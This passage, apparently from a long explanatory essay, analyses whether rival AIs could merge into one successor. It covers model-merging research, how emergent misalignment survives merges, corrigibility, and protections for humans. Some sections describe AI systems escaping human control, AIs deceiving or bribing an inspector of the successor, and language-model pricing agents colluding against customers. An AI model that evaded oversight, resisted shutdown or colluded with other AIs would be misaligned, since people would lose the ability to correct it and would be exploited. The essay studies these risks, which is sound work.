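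The parliament is less helpful for judging whether the parties to a merger would accept the result. An AI with 5% of the resources can refuse to merge, and it will if it could do better alone, whereas a moral theory with 5% of the delegates stays in the parliament even if it never gets anything.

Bostrom's trick also depends on delegates not knowing the real voting rule. Newberry and Ord suggest that one could similarly stipulate that delegates have no incentive to misreport their preferences. But two AIs would find out how their successor makes decisions before handing anything over. In the example with 80% credence, the stronger AI would see that the real voting rule left it with 7 and would refuse the deal.

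Software that represents moral theories can vote tactically, though the theories themselves cannot. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) studies agents that learn by trial and error while several theories vote on their actions. Tactical voting sometimes led to decisions that didn't reflect how much was at stake or that missed a good compromise. The paper's alternative adjusts each theory's votes by variance normalization, but an irrelevant option can then change the decision.

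Unlike a successor, a person may also have reasons to override theories that all agree. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) argues that a theory's influence should depend on the situation. For example, theories that judge actions by their consequences assume that the agent can predict those consequences, which is often false. The paper shows that taking context into account can violate the weak Pareto principle, so the agent may choose an option that every theory ranks below another. It defends this as a variation of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Two AIs would have no reason to accept a successor that did this, since both would prefer a different one.

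Credences also differ from the weights in a merge. A good argument can change how likely someone thinks utilitarianism is to be true, and they may want their decisions to change accordingly. The staple AI's weight reflects what it can offer or threaten, which an argument about ethics need not change.

Finally, a philosopher can choose a disagreement point because it leads to sensible decisions, but the disagreement point between two AIs depends on what each would do without a deal. The moral marketplace comes closest to their situation if each AI's resources are secure, since each could then spend its own share as it liked. If one AI can seize or destroy the other's share, the disagreement point is a war between them.

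## What averaging trained neural networks shows

Nobody can reliably write down how much a current AI values each option, as philosophers can for a moral theory, because the AI's goals, if it has any, lie somewhere in billions of parameters. But engineers can average the parameters of two networks. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe how this grew from a niche technique into a mainstream way to combine the skills of language models without further training. These averages are the closest anyone has come to merging two AIs, so they offer some evidence about whether a merged network would behave like a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of the original AIs' utility functions.

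### Reward soups

Developers usually pre-train a language model on a large amount of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a cheap way to balance several rewards. With two rewards, it works as follows:

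1. Make two copies of the same pre-trained network.
2. Fine-tune each copy on a different reward, which gives two sets of parameters, θ₁ and θ₂.
3. Average them: θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, where λ is between 0 and 1.
4. Try several values of λ and keep the one that best fits the user's preferences.

The result is called a reward soup. The usual alternative is to train one network on a weighted sum of the rewards, which is also how one might train a successor with a goal of Harsanyi's form. That method takes a new training run for every set of weights. A reward soup needs only one run per reward, and changing λ afterwards requires no further training.

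In one experiment, the first reward measured a news summary's completeness and the second measured its accuracy. Given a story about a vampire scare in Malawi, the copy trained for completeness wrote that mobs had been killing suspected vampires and that the United Nations and the US embassy had declared no-go zones. The copy trained for accuracy mentioned only vigilante violence, panic and death. At λ = 0.8, the averaged network still mentioned the suspected vampires but left out the no-go zones.

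### Why a straight average can work

Averaging the parameters of two good networks may produce a useless one, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Reward soups depend on linear mode connectivity, which two networks have if performance does not get noticeably worse anywhere on the straight line between their parameters.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested this on image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained two copies of a network on the same images in different random orders, then measured the error at 30 points along the line between the copies' weights. The barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error of the two copies. When the copies were made before any training, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. When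 they were made after 3% of training for ResNet-20, or 20% for the larger ResNet-50, the barrier almost disappeared.

Rame and colleagues adapt the definition to several rewards. They require that, for every reward Rₖ,

Rₖ((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)Rₖ(θ₁) + λRₖ(θ₂)

If each reward belongs to a different party, the right side is party k's expected reward from a lottery that picks the second copy with probability λ. The condition therefore means that every party does at least as well under the average as under the lottery. Rame and colleagues also need a stronger hypothesis, that the averages trace out the whole frontier.

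Networks trained separately from the start usually fail the condition because their neurons are in different orders. Suppose a tiny network has two hidden neurons. The first outputs the input x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts the second output from the first, so it always returns x. Its incoming parameters are 1 and −1, and its outgoing parameters are also 1 and −1. If we swap the neurons, the network still returns x, but both pairs of parameters become −1 and 1. Averaging the two sets of parameters gives all zeros, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input.

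As Song and Zheng explain, a network with L hidden layers of n neurons each has (n!)^L equivalent orderings of its neurons. Fine-tuned copies of the same network avoid mismatched orderings because they inherit the original's order. According to *Model Merging* (2026), plain averaging destroys what networks have learned if they don't share a starting network.

Matching up the networks' neurons before averaging doesn't reliably help. *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging* (2025) reports tests on BERT language models fine-tuned with different random seeds. Matching lowered the barrier from 1.38 to 1.11 on a test of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.65 on a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

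Merging does not always work for networks fine-tuned from the same model either. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) describes merging copies of one model that researchers had fine-tuned to translate English into different languages. For Indian languages, which the original model translated badly, the merged models failed. For German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, most remained usable and the best slightly outperformed the original on average, but they lost most of the improvement from fine-tuning. A single network trained on all four languages did about as well as the models fine-tuned for each one, so lack of capacity does not explain the loss.

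### When the average maximizes the weighted sum

Suppose a network has one parameter, θ, and the two rewards are −θ² and −(θ − 1)². Fine-tuning one copy of the network on each reward takes the first copy to θ = 0 and the second to θ = 1. Their average is 0.5, which also maximizes the sum of the rewards. The average maximizes the sum because the rewards have the same curvature, meaning they fall equally fast as θ moves away from their respective best values.

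Now suppose the second reward is −4(θ − 1)². The second copy still ends up at 1, so the average is still 0.5, but the sum of the two rewards is highest at 0.8.

| θ | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the average | −0.25 | −1.00 | −1.25 |
| 0.8, the optimum | −0.64 | −0.16 | −0.80 |

For two rewards of this kind with weights w₁ and w₂ and curvatures η₁ and η₂, Rame and colleagues' result gives the best mixing coefficient as

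λ = w₂η₂ / (w₁η₁ + w₂η₂)

With equal weights and curvatures of 1 and 4, λ is 0.8. Setting λ to the second party's weight, 0.5, is correct only if the curvatures are equal.

The average at 0.5 is still Pareto optimal, since any change in θ lowers one of the rewards. By the supporting-line argument, it maximizes some weighted sum of the rewards, here with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Two parties that agreed to an equal average would unknowingly have given the first reward four times the weight of the second.

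One could see this as an advantage, because the average ignores the scale of each reward, as the Nash bargaining solution does. But the average does depend on how the network encodes its behaviour, and neither party cares about the encoding. If the network stored θ² instead of θ, the two copies would still be at 0 and 1, but their average would be θ² = 0.5, or θ ≈ 0.71.

With more parameters, averaging can also waste value. Suppose there are two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

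R₁ = −4x² − y²

R₂ = −(x − 1)² − 4(y − 1)²

The first party cares more about x and the second more about y. The copies end up at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their average at (0.5, 0.5) gives each party −1.25. At (0.2, 0.8), each party gets −0.8. No value of λ reaches that point, because a single λ moves both parameters by the same fraction. A successor trained on the sum would reach it, because the sum gives each party more influence over the parameter it cares about more.

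Rame and colleagues prove an upper bound on this loss. The bound increases with the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures for any parameter. Here that ratio is 4, and the loss equals the bound. Choosing a separate λ for each parameter could in principle avoid the loss, but this would require estimating the curvatures for billions of parameters.

### How close reward soups came

Rame and colleagues compared reward soups with networks trained on weighted sums of rewards. They used the language model LLaMA-7b for tasks such as summarizing news, answering technical questions and writing film reviews. Other networks captioned pictures, generated images, located objects, answered questions about pictures and made a simulated humanoid walk.

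The table shows the results for three tasks where the researchers compared whole fronts. Each number is the area between a method's front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

| Task | Reward soup | Training on weighted sums |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Captioning pictures | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The results were also usually close on the other tasks. Training on the sum did slightly better for the walking humanoid, which had one reward for speed alone and another that also penalized forceful movements. Reward soups did better at generating images, where the rewards were two models of aesthetic taste. Giving the second copy a share of 10% or 20% even improved the score on the first copy's reward. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging sometimes beats training on the sum because it also smooths out random variation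 between training runs.

The object-location task was harder. Training for small objects made the network worse at finding large ones. An equal average of networks specialized for small, medium and large objects performed about as well as the original network they were all trained from, so the developers could have had a similar compromise without training the specialized networks.

These tests compare reward soups with other trained networks, since nobody knows the true frontier for such tasks. Most of the rewards also favoured similar behaviour. For example, the two aesthetic models rated some images differently, but training on one raised scores on the other too. When Rame and colleagues added a reward inversely correlated with image quality, the reward soups did worse. The researchers expect less favourable results when rewards are completely opposed, because the copies move further apart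 and their curvatures differ more. The paperclip AI and the staple AI would be much closer to this case than to that of two judges of news summaries.

### Attempts to reduce interference

Most later methods work with the changes that fine-tuning makes to a network's parameters. In task arithmetic, engineers subtract the original parameters from those of each fine-tuned copy, multiply each copy's changes by a coefficient, and add the results to the original parameters.

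The changes can interfere with each other. If fine-tuning moved a parameter by +0.3 in one copy and −0.3 in another, averaging cancels the changes, although each copy may need its own value. A method called TIES first discards small changes. For each parameter, it then checks whether the remaining changes are mainly positive or negative and drops those with the opposite sign. With changes of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, it would drop the −0.1. In effect, this is a vote on each parameter in which the losing side gets nothing. Newer subspace methods look for the main directions in which each copy changed and try to keep them from overlapping.

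*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods, including TIES and three subspace methods. For each of four language models with three to eight billion parameters, the study merged random selections from 12 public fine-tuned versions and ran 16 standard tests on the results. The versions had not been trained for clearly separate tasks, and some of their objectives may have conflicted. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably improved on the original model, generally by less than 1%. The more sophisticated methods mostly performed about as well as the original.

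The coefficients also don't show how much influence each copy has. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, warns that the network with larger parameters can dominate a plain average. If one copy's training moved a parameter by +0.1 and the other's by −0.5, their equal average moves it by −0.2. A party could therefore try to gain influence over the merge by exaggerating its changes, much as it can gain by exaggerating its utilities in a weighted sum.

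### Averaging the judges

Engineers also combine reward models, which are networks that predict how much people will like an answer. This comes closer to Dai's idea of combining only the parts of the AIs' networks that encode their goals.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes two ways to combine reward models. An ensemble keeps several models and combines their scores, for example by taking the mean or the lowest score. The mean corresponds to a weighted sum with equal weights, and the lowest score to a rule that protects the least satisfied party. WARM, a method from 2024, instead averages the parameters of several reward models into one network, which takes less compute to run. Both methods are meant to make it harder for a language model to get high scores by exploiting one reward model's mistakes.

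Averaging doesn't help if all the reward models make the same mistake. In an experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), WARM and two other kinds of reward model all scored biased answers higher than unbiased ones. Reinforcement learning with each of the three made the language model more biased, and the bias grew much faster with WARM. Since the combined models usually represent the same people's preferences, the experiment shows little about combining the goals of rivals.

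### What survives a merge

A party that agreed to an average would want to know how much of its behaviour would remain. The best evidence comes from safety research. A language model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged such models with models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which show the same broad misalignment, and with models fine-tuned on a harmless task.

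The table shows how much of the broad misalignment survived as the partner's share increased. For the misaligned partner, 100% would mean that the merged model's misalignment equaled the weighted average of the two original models' misalignment.

| Model | Partner | 10% share | 30% share | 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Misaligned | 89% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmless | 78% | 37% | 1% |
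| Llama-3.1-8B | Misaligned | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless | 77% | 19% | 1% |

The averaged model kept almost all the behaviour that the two original models had in common, but it lost behaviour unique to one of them much faster than that model's share of the average fell. If two parties averaged their parameters equally, one could end up with almost none of its distinctive behaviour, even though each might expect to keep half.

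Averaging with a harmless partner reduced the models' broad misalignment more than their tendency to give the kind of harmful advice they had trained on. When the partner had a 40% share of the average, the Qwen medical model kept 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Someone who tested the merged model only with general questions might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

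The merging method also affects how much misalignment remains. With a 10% share for the harmless partner, a plain average kept 85% of the Qwen medical model's broad misalignment, while TIES kept 48%. TIES also removed more of the medical behaviour, so it was more destructive in general.

Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, which are small sets of parameters that fine-tuning adds to an otherwise unchanged network. In most tests they scaled the partner's adapter to match the size of the first. Without this scaling, a 10% share for one well-behaved partner was enough to remove both kinds of harmful behaviour.

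*AlignMerge* (2025) reports that in another study, by Hammoud and colleagues (2024), a single misaligned model could dominate a merge, making the merged model more toxic and easier to trick into breaking its rules. Some merges of individually safe models were also highly misaligned. The two studies used different merges and measured different behaviour, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but together they give little support for a general rule about which model's behaviour will prevail.

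Merging can also weaken the effects of safety training when the other model has no harmful goal. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging models trained to follow instructions with the base models they came from. The merged models' scores on a test of avoiding toxic language fell to around the base models' level, roughly 43% to 60%, while their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

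An average may also lack abilities that a jointly trained successor would have. Zhou and Rodolà studied networks that answer questions about another model's internal activity. One was trained to classify this activity, another to answer questions about the model's instructions, and a third to do both. Zhou and Rodolà then tested whether the networks could find a secret word that a model was hiding, a task none of them had been trained on. The jointly trained network succeeded 23.7% of the time. Neither specialist exceeded 9.5%, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%.

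### How far the analogy goes

These experiments show that one network's behavior can sometimes be a compromise between two rewards without anyone writing down the combined goal. This is evidence against the view that AIs would need explicit utility functions to merge. But an engineer chose which networks to combine and set the coefficients, without any agreement between the networks. None of them had a disagreement point or could refuse.

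*MAP* (2024) points out that most merging methods aim for the best average performance with equal weight on every task, which assumes that the user has no preference between tasks. The paper offers a way to find merges for other preferences, but they are still the user's. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) comes closer to bargaining by treating specialized parts of a single network as players and combining them with the Nash bargaining solution. But the designers define the players' utilities and their fallback, so the method avoids the strategic problems of bargaining, such as players threatening each other, hiding their goals or joining rival coalitions.

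Averaging also combines behaviour rather than goals. A successor whose goal is a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions could work out what to do with an unexpected discovery, such as a region rich in iron. An averaged network might also behave sensibly there, but only if the compromise it shows in tests extends to the new situation. Nothing in its parameters identifies how much weight it should give each agent's utility function.

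The need for a common ancestor limits the analogy further. Two AIs trained from scratch by different companies could not simply average their parameters, and if their architectures differed, their parameters might not correspond at all. The AIs would have to train a new successor, perhaps on a weighted sum of rewards. Copies of one model can merge much more easily, but they are more likely to share goals, so they have less to bargain about.

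The closest realistic case is two companies that have fine-tuned the same public model for conflicting purposes. They could compute averages for many values of λ, measure how well each average serves each company, and bargain over those results, which would avoid the mistake of treating λ as a party's weight. But they could measure only the behaviours they thought to test, and a merge can remove one behaviour while leaving a closely related one intact.

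## What merging AIs would mean for humans

A merge between AIs could save the lives of people who have no part in the deal, because a war between two AIs strong enough to fight over the universe would probably kill many bystanders. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, counts a catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems as an existential risk. Such a failure could happen even if each AI were aligned with its owner, since AIs that faithfully serve rival owners can still fight. Torges also thinks developers can't safely leave the problem to the AIs. Developers could build separate systems that are compatible enough to avoid destructive conflict, or build a single system together.

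Critch and Russell hope that joint ownership could spare nations an arms race, and Critch gives this as his main reason for working on the theorem. Suppose two nations are equally likely to win such a race, but rushing means the winner's AI has only a 60% chance of working properly. If winning with a working AI is worth 10 and any other outcome is worth 0, each nation expects 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3 from racing. If they instead build a shared system without rushing, it might have a 90% chance of working and be worth 7 to each as a compromise, so each expects 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Even a nation with a 90% chance of winning the race expects only 5.4 from it. Other countries also benefit, because their risk of living with a faulty AI falls from 40% to 10%.

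Critch and Russell also imagine more ordinary shared systems, such as office software that a team controls or household robots that take instructions from a family. The parties in these cases are people. If the parties are AIs instead, people get weight only if one of the AIs cares about them or if they can bargain for it themselves. Since a party with a better fallback gets more weight, people who have nothing to offer or withhold may get none.

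### Whether law would protect people

Hanson's blog post *Prefer Law to Values* argued that people should worry less about what robots value and more about whether robots and people accept the same law. He compared this to choosing a country to move to. Most people would look for a place where they could prosper without fear of theft or violence, and would hardly care how the locals answered a survey about values. Once robots are far more capable than people, the choice is more like deciding where to retire. Retired people have few skills to sell, but they can live comfortably if others respect their property. Hanson expected humans to have a long and prosperous future if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans.

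Dai replied in 2019 that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Under a shared law, a robot that seizes a pensioner's savings also threatens other robots' property, so they have a reason to stop it. After a complete merge, there are no other robots to stop it. Dai concluded that trying to preserve today's legal institutions for the AI era would probably be futile.

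Hanson found it implausible that AIs would be vastly better at coordination. Another critic expected cooperation to become easier, but only gradually, in line with centuries-old trends in conflict resolution that most technologies have not disrupted. Dai answered that designers can explore many more kinds of minds than evolution did, and that competition will favour those that coordinate well. The second critic doubted this, because an agent may do even better by benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing its share. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with some way of making it mutual.

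Gradual change would give people more time to respond, but it might not make them safer. One of Dai's readers gave the example of the European powers, which fought each other constantly and still divided up much of the world more or less peacefully. A Native American leader who expected protection from the laws that Europeans used among themselves would have been disastrously wrong. This is a problem for Hanson's argument even if AIs never merge, since separate AIs could also treat people under different laws from the ones they use among themselves. One commenter on Hanson's post added that a shared law must include effective ways to prevent the centralization of power, and a complete merge would centralize power as far as possible.

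### Merging with an AI that people can switch off

AI safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change how it works. Dai doubts that such an AI could merge with one that isn't corrigible, or with one that is corrigible in a different way. Suppose only the paperclip AI is corrigible. If its owner can also shut down or alter the successor, the staple AI has handed everything to a machine that the owner controls. If the owner can't, the paperclip AI has helped build something that escapes human control.

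The staple AI might nevertheless accept an off switch. Suppose it expects a utility of 4 from war, 7 from the compromise, and 0 if the owner shuts the successor down. It still gains from merging if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is below 3/7, or about 43%. It would be much less willing to let the owner alter the successor, because the owner could delete staples from the goal and keep all the resources for paperclips. Merging is meant to prevent anyone from undoing the deal, and an owner with that power could undo it.

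The parties could look for a narrower form of control, such as a switch that stops the successor and returns each party's assets, or one that requires the consent of both AIs' owners. Both options would reduce safety. Returning the assets would restore an AI that people might not be able to control, and requiring both owners' consent would let one owner block a shutdown that the other considered urgent.

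Dai concluded that if coordination is an important part of what makes an AI competitive, a safety method that keeps AIs under human control but prevents them from joining coalitions may leave them too weak to matter. A corrigible AI could still sign contracts, so this concern is most serious where merging works much better than a contract.

### Pressure to simplify values

People might also change their own goals to make merging easier. In his 2025 exchange with Ngo, Dai argued that if expected utility maximizers can merge easily, other agents, including humans and the AIs that serve them, will want to become expected utility maximizers, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. They would probably do this before they fully understood what their utility functions should be, and they could not correct any mistakes in them after a merge.

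Ngo gave an example of how simple goals can help in a negotiation. Suppose a small council decides how the world will use advanced AI. A dictator can bring a country into the deal in exchange for a seat. A democracy may hesitate because its citizens disagree about whether their current leader should have so much power.

He was still fairly optimistic, for three reasons. The universe is very big, so there is a lot of room for deals that benefit everyone. Few existing agents want much simpler goals, so they have a strong incentive to work together to limit this kind of competition. He also suggested a "generational contract", in which powerful agents keep spending some of their resources on the values of their weaker ancestors, so that successive generations have less reason to fight.

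Suppose a contract requires every generation of AIs to devote 1% of its resources to its predecessors' values. A generation with a 10% chance of losing power to successors with a hundred times its resources gives up 1% of its resources and expects the equivalent of 0.1 × 1% × 100 = 10% in return. This is a good deal if its successors will honour the contract only towards generations that honoured it themselves. But a merged successor that controls everything and expects nobody to replace it gains nothing by keeping the contract. It would need another reason to do so. For example, it might be updateless and keep the contract because it would have agreed to it before knowing that it would come last.

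Another participant in the discussion doubted that the size of the universe would help much, because he gave most weight to values for which twice the resources are twice as good. But he agreed that people might not need to simplify their goals. An AI could follow a short instruction to keep humans alive and later return their resources. This would cover whatever humans turn out to want, without anyone having to write it down.

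### How small a share could be enough

A successor might have to give up very little to spare humans. Suppose human utility rises steadily from 0 to 10 as people's share of the universe grows from nothing to 1%, and stays at 10 after that. The AIs' combined goal is worth 10 if it gets everything, and proportionally less if it gets less. If human utility has weight w and the AIs' goal has weight 1 − w, giving humans 1% adds 10w to the weighted sum and subtracts 0.1(1 − w). The successor therefore gives people everything they want if w is above 1/101, or about 1%, and nothing if w is below that. The small sacrifice helps people only if the successor cares about them at all, and it would no longer be small if they wanted half the universe.

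If the AIs stayed separate, one that spent even a little on humans could fall behind one that spent nothing. Suppose one AI reinvests all its gains and grows by 10% a year, while another spends a hundredth of its gains on people and grows by 9.9%. After 1,000 years, the first is about two and a half times as large as the second. Merging would end this competition, so a successor that gave humans some weight could keep providing for them without a rival outgrowing it.

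The weight on humans could come from the AIs' own values. The talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) argues that a merged mind's values would come from the minds that join it, since a mind that doesn't care about paperclips has no reason to join one that does. It therefore recommends aligning as many AIs as possible and giving them overlapping values, even if none is perfectly aligned. A weighted sum supports this advice. If ten AIs merge with equal weights, and three of them put 5% of their own weight on humans, the successor puts 1.5% on humans, which is more than enough in the example above.

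The talk is more cautious about the conditions for such an outcome. Cooperative values develop among agents with roughly equal power, because a group can then restrain any one member. Even the most powerful AI can be weaker than all the others combined, so a coalition could still restrain it. But such a coalition protects humans only if enough of its members care about them, or if humans have some power of their own. The talk tentatively suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so that people could take part.

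### Humans as parties to the merge

People could also demand a share while they still own the data centres and power stations that AIs need. Like Powell's declining power, they should want a binding deal early, because they will have less to offer and less ability to refuse as AIs become more capable. But Dai's worry about simplified values is a reason to wait. People could avoid some of this conflict by securing resources early and deciding later how to use them.

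People would then need assurance that their share would last. After a complete merge, no court or rival could force the successor to honour it, so the protection would have to be part of the successor's goal. The AIs could monitor the successor's construction together, but people might not understand what they saw. They would need an AI they trusted to inspect the successor for them, and the other AIs could try to deceive or bribe that inspector.

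The wording of the successor's goal would matter too. If the goal measured only how many humans were alive, the easiest way to satisfy it might be to keep people barely alive. A right to resources that people control themselves would be harder to distort, though someone would have to define who counts as a person and who speaks for humanity.

Critch and Russell's shifting weights create another danger, because AIs would probably predict the world better than people do. Suppose humans start with a weight of 20%, about twenty times what they need in the example above. The successor then makes seven measurements. The AIs had given each result a probability of 0.8, and the humans had given it 0.5. The humans' weight falls to about 0.9%, and the successor stops giving them anything.

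Giving people a larger starting weight would take little from the AIs, because people in this example never want more than 1% of the universe. With a starting weight of 53%, people would keep their share through ten such measurements. But to keep it through a hundred, they would need a starting weight more than a billion billion times that of the AIs. Setting a minimum weight or guaranteeing the share itself would be simpler. People who already have all they want gain nothing from winning a bet, so they should be glad to be excluded from the betting.

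Humans could also adopt the AIs' prior before the merge, which would keep the weights fixed. The AIs could mislead people by reporting a false prior, but the successor would also rely on it when planning for the AIs. The AIs would therefore have the most reason to lie about matters that affect only humans.

### Whether AI agents already collude

Experiments on pricing offer some evidence of how AI agents behave towards people outside their group, because sellers who collude profit at their customers' expense. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market over many rounds. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits but not the rules that determined demand. The researchers told them to maximize profit over a short or long period and did not ask them to cooperate.

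| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Differences in patience or information weakened collusion, as did adding a fourth or fifth seller. Differences in model size did not weaken it, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Pairing a patient agent with a simpler learning algorithm kept prices within 2% to 8% of the competitive level.

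*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents with optimized prompts colluded more stably than ordinary agents and kept colluding in markets with different demand.

High prices do not prove that the agents have anything like an agreement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier research that searched agents' written plans and found that some aimed to avoid price wars. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether agents would punish a rival for cheating. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets. Only one of nine prompted language models punished the cut in the pricing game. Others kept prices high by following rules that did not depend on the market, and most agents that wrote about price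 wars never started one.

Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of rival. It learned to keep prices high but not to punish cuts when the rival copied its last price, and it learned to match cuts when the rival undercut it. When each trained model played against a copy of itself, both kinds of pair could earn the same cartel profits, but only the model trained against the undercutting rival ever enforced the high prices, and it did so in only four of nine training runs.

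Keppo and colleagues argue that policy should focus on prices, because high prices hurt customers whatever the agents are thinking. This is reasonable for judging harm to customers. But to predict whether AIs could maintain a deal at humans' expense, we also need to know how they would respond to a member that broke it, and Tran and Yu's results suggest that current agents enforce deals poorly.

The pricing agents also kept separate goals, so each could gain by undercutting the others. This temptation helps make cartels fragile and protect their customers. Merging would remove it, so the sellers could keep prices high without having to punish anyone for undercutting.
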